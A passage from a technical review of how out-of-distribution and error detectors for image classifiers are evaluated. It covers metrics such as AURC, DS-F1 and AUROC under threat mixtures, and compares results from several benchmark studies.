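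Hand's alternative, the H measure, averages each classifier's lowest cost over the same distribution of cost ratios. Somebody has to choose that distribution, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommends reporting one result based on the researcher's own beliefs about the costs and another based on a common standard. It also proposes an asymmetric standard for problems in which one group is much rarer than the other. A simpler addition to an OOD benchmark would be the ROC curve or the individual scores, from which operators could work out the cost at their own prevalence.

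## Foreign images and wrong predictions are different targets

The cost calculations for detectors A and B left out the classifier's wrong predictions on ID images. An operator who installs a detector to prevent wrong answers has to count those too. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should grade detectors on how well they catch the classifier's errors rather than foreign images.

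They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. Every input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The detectors stay the same, and only the labels for grading them change. Nobody has to decide how much blur makes a photograph foreign, because all that matters is whether the prediction is right. But the labels now depend on the classifier. Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes, so the same photograph can be OMS for one and not for the other.

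The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each target if the benchmark counted changes in appearance as OOD. OpenOOD v1.5 does not count them as OOD.

| Image | Prediction | OOD target | OMS target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | accept | accept |
| Familiar | wrong | accept | reject |
| Known class, changed appearance | right | reject | accept |
| Known class, changed appearance | wrong | reject | reject |
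| New class | always wrong | reject | reject |

### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 ID images and 1,000 images of new classes. It mislabels 2,000 of the ID images and all 1,000 of the new-class images. One detector separates ID from OOD images perfectly, so it rejects all the new-class images and none of the mislabeled ID images. Another detector rejects 700 of the new-class images, 1,200 of the mislabeled ID images and 800 correctly labeled ones.

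| | No detector | Perfect OOD detector | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,000 | 10,000 | 8,300 |
| Correct answers accepted | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Error rate among accepted images | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The perfect OOD detector catches only a third of the errors. The imperfect one catches 63%, though it would score poorly on an OOD benchmark because it misses 30% of the foreign images and rejects 20% of the familiar ones. The imperfect detector also rejects more images, but that alone doesn't explain its lower error rate. Rejecting another 1,700 images at random would leave the perfect detector's error rate at about 20%.

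The imperfect OOD detector prevents 900 more wrong answers than the perfect one but withholds 800 right answers. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least nine-tenths as much harm as withholding a right one.

No real detector could catch every error and accept every correct answer. Someone who had such a detector for the cat-and-dog classifier could classify cats and dogs perfectly by switching every rejected answer to the other label.

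### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how far the two targets differ on common datasets. They used the same six classifiers and three kinds of threat (new classes, changes in appearance and adversarial attacks) as Dang and colleagues. They paired each of the three ID sets with three OOD sets of each kind, which made 27 OOD sets and, with two network designs, 54 scenarios.

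To simulate a perfect OOD detector, they used the true ID and OOD labels as its decisions. They then measured its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it rejected. Over the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar images. Its precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, was 1 in these scenarios, because the classifier has no correct label to give an image from a new class.

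Recall was worse for changes in appearance and for attacks, and precision also fell. For example, brightening CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of the predictions correct. If the brightened photographs count as foreign, a perfect OOD detector rejects all those correct predictions.

The recall figures depend on the classifier's accuracy $a$ and on the numbers of ID and OOD images in the test. With new classes as the OOD set, a perfect OOD detector has a recall of

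$$\frac{N_{\text{OOD}}}{N_{\text{OOD}}+(1-a)\,N_{\text{ID}}}.$$

The next table works this out for 10,000 ID images.

| New-class images | Recall at 77% accuracy | Recall at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 26,032 (the size of SVHN's test split) | 92% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 4% | 17% |

The median of 0.93 therefore does not predict performance in use. When new classes are rare, most errors are on familiar images, and even a perfect OOD detector misses nearly all of them.

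Guérin and colleagues also tested six real detectors under both targets. These were Mahalanobis, Outside-the-Box, and MSP and energy, each with and without ReAct. They compared each pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one detector was consistently better over the 54 scenarios. The detectors ranked differently under the two targets. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall when the target was errors but not when it was OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was also clearest for errors.

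All the detectors except Outside-the-Box, which has no threshold, ran at the threshold that gave the best F1. Finding that threshold requires the labels of the test images, which an operator wouldn't have. Recall and precision change with the threshold, so part of the difference between the rankings may come from the choice of thresholds rather than from how well the scores order the images.

A detector for the OMS target can also be built without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. Detectors such as Outside-the-Box learn what is normal from all the training images. Few of these are misclassified (127 of 50,000 for one ResNet in the study), but those few tend to be outliers, and including them widens the range that the detector accepts. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, Outside-the-Box's average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision stayed at 0.68 after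 rounding, although the statistical test showed a small, consistent decline.

### Risk, coverage and AURC

A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors get through at every threshold. If the detector accepts the set $A(\tau)$ out of $N$ images at threshold $\tau$, then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{|A(\tau)|}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\text{wrong predictions in }A(\tau)}{|A(\tau)|}.$$

In the example of 11,000 images, the perfect OOD detector has a coverage of 91% and a selective risk of 20%, and the imperfect one has 75% and 13%. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage,

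$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 \text{risk}(c)\,dc,$$

and lower is better.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC for any detector meant to catch a classifier's errors. The older measure is AUROC with errors and correct predictions as the two groups, which Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for MSP. Jaeger and colleagues object to it because some methods change the classifier as well as the score, and so change which predictions are errors. A method that makes the classifier worse might get a higher AUROC by adding errors that are easy to catch.

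Two invented classifiers, each with five predictions, show the difference. The table lists their predictions from most to least confident.

| Classifier | Predictions | Risk at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage | AURC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0, 0, 33%, 25%, 40% | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| D | right, right, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 33%, 25%, 20% | 0.157 | 0.50 |

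D's confidence is no better than chance at identifying its error, but D makes only one error while C makes two. At every level of coverage, D's users see no more wrong answers than C's users do. D therefore has the better AURC, although C has the better AUROC.

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this with ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate whether a prediction is right. They compared it with the softmax probability averaged over 50 runs of a network, with random units switched off in each run. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But training with units switched off had made the other method's classifier more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was better, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

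AURC has a weakness too, because it gives a lot of weight to errors among the most confident predictions. If D's single error had been its most confident prediction, D's AURC would be 0.457, more than twice C's, even though C makes twice as many errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), co-written by Jaeger, Lüth and a third member of the team, later found that AURC fails key requirements for such a metric and proposed a replacement, AUGRC.

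### MSP against newer scores

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from four research fields. Researchers had rarely compared methods across these fields. The methods included OOD detection scores, such as the maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance, and techniques built to catch errors, such as ConfidNet. The comparison covered a convolutional network and a ViT on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and medical images.

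The evaluation used ordinary test splits, corrupted images, new classes, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. An example of the last is a kind of ape missing from the training data of a classifier that separates apes from bears. The classifier can still label this ape correctly, but it is more likely to fail.

The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of three scores for the ViT on CIFAR-100. The share of errors differs between rows, so values should only be compared within a row.

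| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test split | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

MSP is best on the first three rows, where the classifier can be right or wrong about a known class. The OOD scores beat MSP only on new classes, and on the house numbers Mahalanobis does not beat MSP even there. With the convolutional network, the maximum logit also did worse than MSP on the new classes from CIFAR-10. No published method in the study beat the softmax baselines (MSP and its averaged version) across the range of tests.

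For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong, because AURC would otherwise have mixed the detection of new classes with the detection of ordinary errors. The new-class results therefore don't show how well a score detects both at once, as it would have to in use.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had been lowering MSP's measured performance. A confident network produces softmax probabilities so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds them to exactly 1, and MSP can no longer rank those predictions. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. They used 64-bit numbers in their study and warn that OOD comparisons with ViTs may have understated MSP's performance.

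### Two scores with two thresholds

If one score is better at finding errors on known classes and another at finding new classes, a system could use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an image only if an OOD score $s_{\text{OOD}}$ and a confidence score $s_{\text{ID}}$ each reach their own threshold:

$$A=\{x : s_{\text{OOD}}(x)\ge\tau_{\text{OOD}} \text{ and } s_{\text{ID}}(x)\ge\tau_{\text{ID}}\}.$$

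Let $T$ be the number of accepted ID images with correct predictions. Precision is $T/|A|$, the share of accepted predictions that are right, and recall is $T/N_{\text{ID}}$, the share of all ID images that end up with an accepted, correct answer. Their first measure, DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring), is the best F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach:

$$\text{DS-F1}=\max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}}\frac{2\,T}{|A|+N_{\text{ID}}}.$$

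In the example of 11,000 images, this F1 is 0.76 without a detector, 0.80 with the perfect OOD detector and 0.79 with the imperfect one. The imperfect detector has the lower error rate but also the lower F1, because F1 penalizes it for withholding 800 correct answers. The formula implies that rejecting more images raises F1 only if the share of correct predictions among them is below half the current F1, or below 40% at an F1 of 0.80. An operator who worries more about wrong answers would also reject images with a higher share of correct predictions.

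The second measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC to two thresholds:

$$\text{DS-AURC}=\int_0^1 \min\{\text{risk}(\tau_{\text{OOD}},\tau_{\text{ID}}) : \text{ID coverage}=u\}\,du.$$

Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share $u$ of the ID images, and the formula uses the pair with the lowest risk. Each accepted OOD image adds to the risk because it counts as an error, but it doesn't add to the coverage, which here includes only ID images.

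Two scores can never do worse than one on these measures, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a single-score detector. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than whether there is one. The table compares using MSP in both roles with the best result from pairing MSP with a separate OOD score. Near-OOD results come before the slash and far-OOD results after it. DS-F1 is in per cent, and DS-AURC is multiplied by 1,000. DeiT-B and DINOv3 are both transformer networks, and DINOv3 is more accurate.

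| Classifier | DS-F1, MSP only | DS-F1, best pairing | DS-AURC, MSP only | DS-AURC, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.42 / 57.03 | 67.67 / 59.16 | 202 / 368 | 196 / 313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet-1K | 70.55 / 79.05 | 70.70 / 79.60 | 241 / 98 | 226 / 77 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet-1K | 75.42 / 84.38 | 76.82 / 85.33 | 168 / 48 | 146 / 39 |

For the first two classifiers, a separate OOD score adds a quarter of a point or less to DS-F1 on near-OOD images. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that OOD scores help mainly with far-OOD images. DINOv3 is a partial exception, since its DS-F1 rises more on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. The table also makes the pairings look a little better than they are, because it shows whichever OOD score did best on the test.

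A score that detects poorly by itself can still be the best partner for MSP. On CIFAR-100, the best far-OOD results came from pairing MSP with Gram, which compares correlations between activations with those seen in training. Gram alone had the lowest F1 of all the scores. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separates correct from incorrect ID predictions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.03%, so the pair relies on Gram to detect novelty and on MSP to detect errors.

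DS-F1 uses the best thresholds, and finding them requires labels. Li, Sha and colleagues also tried a more realistic procedure, in which they set the thresholds with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, then tested them with MNIST digits as OOD. F1 was 24.4% for MSP alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for the two together. The pair would have reached 31.9% with the best thresholds for the digits. Setting the thresholds without the digits therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, far more than the 1.1 points gained by using both scores instead of ReAct alone.

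The joint measures can also change which classifier looks best. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another and mixes their labels. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 77.3%) and better at flagging MNIST digits with KLM, a score that compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class. But its MSP was worse at ranking correct predictions above errors, and the standard network scored better on the joint measures DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

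That result depends on the OOD score. The next table gives far-OOD averages for four OOD scores, again with MSP as the confidence score. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the output of an already trained classifier.

| OOD score | DS-F1, standard | DS-F1, CutMix | DS-AURC, standard | DS-AURC, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 57.1 | 55.9 | 351 | 391 |
| ViM | 58.9 | 56.1 | 321 | 402 |
| KNN | 58.3 | 59.8 | 335 | 312 |
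| OpenMax | 57.1 | 60.8 | 366 | 350 |

CutMix did better on both measures with KNN and OpenMax. On the near-OOD sets, the standard network did better with every score compared. An operator would therefore need to test the classifier with the two scores it will use.

### Whether detectors measure novelty at all

Guérin and colleagues keep the detectors but change the target from foreign images to wrong predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, keep foreign images as the target and argue that the detectors measure something else. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Scores based on features, meaning the activations before the last layer, measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. An image from a new class can have normal scores of both kinds.

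One cause is that a classifier learns only features that separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, its features for the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely above chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested how much information about novelty the features contain by training a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD, which no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD. Its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect even with the largest network in the study, which was pretrained on images from across the internet. They call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses those features, but it is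 a limit only for linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might do better.

The features often do contain the information, but a detector has no way to select the ones that matter. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than ten points on average. The directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an operator would have to know the foreign images in advance to choose the right directions.

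Logit-based scores fail for a different reason. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence even though the photographs are in-distribution. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

Li, Lu and colleagues also found classes of foreign images on which the classifier was as confident as on familiar images. One of their examples, the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset, is weak evidence because these pictures often show zebras, a known class.

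Several common remedies don't remove the problem:

- Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than ten points.
- An extra class for everything else works only if its training examples resemble the foreign images in use. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "everything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
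- Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate how uncertain the network's parameters are. With enough ID data that uncertainty disappears, while the foreign images don't.

OOD detection depends on how likely an image is under the OOD distribution relative to the ID distribution. A model of the ID data alone seems a more direct solution, but it estimates only the ID likelihood in that ratio. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. The ID values are normally distributed with mean 0 and the OOD values with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1.

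The correct ID model assigns higher OOD scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its peak far below 0, assigns higher OOD scores to larger values and reaches 0.92. The wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD values happen to be high.

Li, Lu and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they call the use of ID-trained classifiers for this task "fundamentally flawed". Many detectors score above 90% on far-OOD sets, so uncertainty and distance often accompany novelty, even though they don't define it. They also say that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Their experiments do show that uncertainty and distance don't always accompany novelty, and that nobody can tell from ID data alone where they will fail to.

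Some of these failures matter less to an operator who wants to prevent errors. A classifier may well mislabel a photograph of several objects, so rejecting it can be sensible. Uncertainty about the label is closer to the OMS target than to the OOD one, which fits MSP's strong results in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. The dogs that the network mistakes for cats are a failure under both targets, because the detector accepts a wrong answer.

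### When novelty is what matters

The case for the OMS target assumes that the user wants to prevent wrong answers, but some users want the foreign images themselves. A biologist who sorts wildlife photographs with a classifier may be looking for species that are not on its list. In the example of 11,000 images, the perfect OOD detector would flag 1,000 photographs, all of unlisted species. The imperfect detector would flag 2,700, but only 700 of them would show unlisted species. It would prevent more errors, but the biologist would have to look through 2,000 photographs of known animals.

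Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is the right target for anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups OOD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection as related problems. Not all of these problems are defined by classification errors.

Whether a species is new also depends on the classifier's list of species. If the biologist retrains the classifier on the same list, its errors change but the new species are still new. Researchers can therefore reuse one set of OOD labels for many classifiers with the same list, but they have to compute OMS labels separately for each one. If the biologist adds a species to the list, its photographs are no longer new.

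Some methods try to detect only those changes in the data that affect the model. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, measure

$$S_f(p,q)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\nabla f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the density of the training data, $q$ is the density of the data in use, and $\nabla f$ is how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. In one experiment, they shifted the data in different directions. Both the prediction error and the size of $S_f$ peaked when the shift ran along the direction to which the model was most sensitive, while a score based on density alone hardly changed. A large shift in a direction that the model ignores can leave $S_f$ near zero. That suits an operator who wants to avoid needless alarms, but it could hide a new species from the biologist.

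The two-threshold rule could serve both kinds of user, because it shows why the system rejected an image. Images with a low $s_{\text{OOD}}$ could go to the biologist, and those with only a low $s_{\text{ID}}$ to someone who corrects labels. This works only if the OOD score stays high when the classifier is wrong about a known species, so a score like Gram suits the first threshold better than MSP.

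## How the mixture of threats changes the ranking

A detector for a wildlife camera has to handle unlisted species, ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, and pictures blurred by rain or darkened by dusk. Operators of other systems also have to expect adversarial images. A detector that handles one of these threats well may handle another badly, so its overall score depends on the threat mixture, meaning the proportions in which the threats arrive.

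### A weighted average

Suppose a share $w_i$ of the images that the detector should reject comes from threat $i$. The OOD distribution is then

$$P_{\text{OOD}} = \sum_i w_i P_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Drawing a random OOD image from this mixture is the same as first drawing a threat, with probability $w_i$, and then drawing an image of that kind. AUROC is the probability that the image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image, so

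$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{AUROC}_i.$$

FPR95, in its more common definition, is also a weighted average. The ID images alone set the threshold, so it is the same for every threat, and the share of OOD images accepted is $\sum_i w_i\,\text{FPR95}_i$.

This doesn't hold for the definition in OpenOOD v1.5, which sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. The threshold therefore depends on the mixture. If a threat makes up 4% of the mixture, a detector can miss all of it and still reach 95% by catching 99% of the rest.

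Take two invented detectors. E has an AUROC of 0.95 against new classes and 0.60 against corrupted images, while F has 0.85 and 0.80. If $w$ is the share of new classes, E leads only when

$$0.95w + 0.60(1-w) > 0.85w + 0.80(1-w),$$

which simplifies to $w > 2/3$.

| Share of new classes | AUROC of E | AUROC of F |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 80% | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| 67% | 0.833 | 0.833 |
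| 50% | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| 10% | 0.635 | 0.805 |

E leads by ten points on a benchmark with only new classes, but F leads by five on one that tests both threats and averages the results. Averaging gives the threats equal weight, which suits only an operator who expects them to be equally common. The ranking stays the same for every mixture only if one detector does at least as well as the other against every threat.

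### Five kinds of threat in BROAD

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, object that researchers test detectors almost entirely on new classes. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet-1K as the ID set and five kinds of threat:

- New classes come from iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.
- Adversarial images come from two standard attack methods, each aimed once at a ResNet-50 and once at a ViT.
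- Synthetic images come from two image generators, with 25 pictures per ImageNet class from each.
- Corrupted images are ImageNet photographs with blur, noise, snow or extra brightness, all at the highest of five strengths.
- Multi-label images are 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known objects at a substantial size.

A classifier that gives one answer per image can't answer correctly for a multi-label photograph, which shows objects from more than one of its classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects, sees a knife next to a hat and answers "hat". They took their multi-label photographs from COCO, a different collection, so a detector might have reacted to the change of source. To check this, they built a similar set with one known object per photograph. Detectors scored close to chance on that set, so on the multi-label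 photographs they were mostly responding to the second object.

They tested 17 scores, and the table shows the AUROC (in per cent) of nine of them on the ViT. DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared softmax probabilities, and DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to the logits. The bottom row is an ensemble they proposed.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corrupted | Multi-label | Average |
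|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| GradNorm | 90.9 | 65.2 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| ReAct | 95.5 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| DOCTOR | 91.3 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 81.6 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
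| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| DICE | 55.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Excluding the ensemble, four different detectors lead the five columns. ViM ranks second on new classes but last of the nine on attacks. DICE is barely better than chance on new classes, the only threat in the usual benchmarks, but it is the best single detector of synthetic images.

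The average weights each of the five kinds of threat at 20%, and the ranking depends heavily on that choice. The all-layer version of Mahalanobis ranks tenth of the 17 scores. Its AUROC on multi-label photographs is 26.1%, so it usually scores them as more familiar than ordinary ones. If an operator never receives such photographs and the other four threats are equally common, the all-layer version's average rises to 85.7% and it ranks first. With the other four still equally common, it beats the last-layer version as long as multi-label photographs make up less than about 11% of the mixture.

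Each column's score also depends on how the sets within it are weighted. MSP's 58.5% for attacks is the average of its scores on four sets, which ranged from 26.6% to 73.6%. The lowest came from an attack aimed at the ViT itself, which left the network more confident than it was on ordinary photographs. An operator who expects that attack would learn little from the average.

Some detectors can be ruled out without knowing the mixture. Guille-Escuret and colleagues call almost all of their detectors Pareto-optimal, meaning no other detector does at least as well on everything. This is true if results on the ResNet-50 and the ViT are counted together. On the ViT alone, six of the 17 detectors do worse than a single other detector in all five columns. One of the six is MSP, which DOCTOR beats in every column, though mostly by less than a point.

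### Ordinary mistakes as part of the mixture

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also ran a version in which the detector had to catch only the images that the classifier got wrong. For attacks and corruptions, the detectors ranked much as before. This suggests that the difference between foreign images and wrong predictions, which Guérin and colleagues stress, matters less for these two threats.

On the ViT, MSP separated mistakes on unaltered ImageNet photographs from correct predictions with an AUROC of 89.2%. SHE, which compares an image's activations with patterns stored from the training data, reached 79.0%, and the all-layer Mahalanobis score reached 54.9%. The order reversed on successful attacks, where all-layer Mahalanobis reached 89.4%, SHE 83.5% and MSP 70.3%.

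SHE had the best average of the 17 scores when ordinary mistakes, attacks and corruptions counted equally. But if an operator faces just ordinary mistakes and attacks, SHE beats MSP only when attacks cause more than about 43% of the errors, which will rarely be true for wildlife cameras.

### An ensemble for an unknown mixture

The ensemble in the last row of the table is meant for operators who don't know which threats to expect. It uses a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to model how the eight scores occur together in familiar images, and flags an image whose combination of scores is improbable under this model. This can expose an odd combination even when each score looks normal.

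Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the model without any foreign images. They trained it on the correctly classified part of 45,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, because misclassified ones tend to have unusual scores. Among detectors with correlated scores, they kept those best at finding ordinary mistakes.

On the ViT, the ensemble beats every individual detector on synthetic and multi-label images and is within three points of the best of them on the other three threats. Last-layer Mahalanobis detects new classes better than the ensemble, so a benchmark with only new classes would rank it higher. But if the other four threats are equally common, Mahalanobis beats the ensemble only when new classes make up more than about 79% of the mixture.

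The ensemble's gain was smaller with the ResNet-50. Its average was 73.87%, only 1.94 points above SHE's 71.93%. The paper's text gives the gain as 4.04 points, but that is relative to ReAct, which averaged 69.83%. The ensemble was also nearly seven points behind MSP on multi-label images.

Running all eight detectors on the ViT takes about 11.5 times as long as classifying the image. An ensemble of five scores takes only 1.25 times as long as classification and still averages 82.7%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the slow scores.

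### Three monitors on 79 datasets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors, which it calls safety monitors, against five categories of threat: new classes, attacks, noise, distributional shift such as snow or rotation, and anomalies, which are faults so severe that the picture loses its meaning. It used 79 test datasets made from CIFAR-10, one German traffic-sign collection and one Belgian one.

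Ferreira and colleagues chose three monitors, one each for the network's input, internal activations and output. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input image and flags it if the reconstruction is poor. Outside-the-Box checks the activations, and ODIN uses the output. The researchers tuned all three on in-distribution (ID) images only.

Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. Random guessing and flagging every image both score 0. The table gives some of the results.

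| Test | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, with Belgian signs as new classes | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, with German signs as new classes | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs, attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs, heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs, heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

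Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. This is true of most rows of the table, but ALOOC was very good at detecting snow on German signs and worse than random at detecting fog on them. Whether it would beat a random monitor on a given road would therefore depend on whether the winters there were snowy or foggy.

ODIN came first on more of the 79 datasets than either of the other two methods, but a statistical comparison of their ranks found no significant difference. That comparison counts every dataset equally, and only three datasets contain new classes, so new classes carry less than 4% of the weight, compared with 20% in BROAD and 100% in the standard OpenOOD test. E would win in the standard OpenOOD test but lose under the other two weightings.

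The monitors also lowered performance when there was no threat. On familiar German signs, the classifier's MCC was 0.96 without a monitor and between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor withheld some of its answers. This loss matters more when a larger share of the stream is familiar.

These results are weak evidence about detectors in general. The classifier was a LeNet, a very small, early network with about 100,000 parameters. MCC also measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, so a detector with a useful score can get a low MCC if the threshold is badly chosen. This may have happened in the test with Belgian signs, where ODIN rejected 99% of the familiar German signs along with all the foreign ones. Each dataset also contained only one threat, so the study didn't test several threats arriving together.

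### When the detector should accept a changed appearance

In the main version of BROAD, a detector has to reject every corrupted photograph, even though the ViT correctly classified 42% of the blurred photographs, 57% of the snowy ones and 76% of the brightened ones.

Full-spectrum evaluation instead counts images of known classes with a changed appearance as ID, so the detector should accept them along with the ordinary ID images. For ImageNet, the added images usually come from ImageNet-V2 (a later test set for the same classes), ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs).

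This adds a mixture on the ID side. If a share $v$ of the ID images has a changed appearance, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-v)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + v\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{changed}},$$

where the two terms compare the OOD images with ordinary and with changed ID images. Benchmark designers choose $v$ through the number of images they add. FPR95 is no longer a simple average in its more common definition, because the added ID images move the threshold.

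Reacting to style raises a detector's score in BROAD and lowers it in a full-spectrum test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) shows how much the ranking of detectors can change. The paper's own detector, RAS, replaces the largest activation with the average largest activation in the training data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, then computes the energy score.

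The table shows the average AUROC, in per cent, over the five OOD sets of OpenOOD. The standard test score is before the slash and the full-spectrum score is after it. The standard scores for MSP, maximum logit, KNN, ViM and Mahalanobis come from Zhang and colleagues. The ASH scores are for the variant that prunes some activations and amplifies the rest.

| Detector | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
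|---|---|---|
| ASH | 90.5 / 67.2 | 89.7 / 76.3 |
| RAS | 89.5 / 63.6 | 86.6 / 70.3 |
| KNN | 88.5 / 62.8 | 82.6 / 66.3 |
| ReAct | 88.1 / 60.9 | 87.2 / 73.6 |
| Maximum logit | 87.8 / 59.7 | 84.3 / 67.3 |
| Energy | 87.5 / 59.0 | 84.0 / 66.7 |
| MSP | 87.4 / 61.4 | 81.6 / 67.7 |
| DICE | 87.2 / 60.6 | 83.8 / 71.4 |
| ViM | 86.2 / 64.4 | 84.4 / 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6 / 61.9 | 66.7 / 58.6 |

On ImageNet-200, ViM moves from ninth place in the standard test to second in the full-spectrum test, while energy drops from sixth to last. Mahalanobis goes from 18 points behind energy to three points ahead. The ranking changes less on ImageNet-1K. ASH and ReAct lead both tests, although DICE climbs from seventh place to third and MSP overtakes energy.

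Every detector's AUROC drops a lot in full-spectrum evaluation. With ImageNet-200 as the ID set and SSB-hard as the OOD set, energy has a full-spectrum AUROC of 47.6% and KNN 44.1%. Both are below the 50% expected by chance, so these detectors more often than not rated a known object as more likely to be OOD than an unknown one.

### Why some rankings survive

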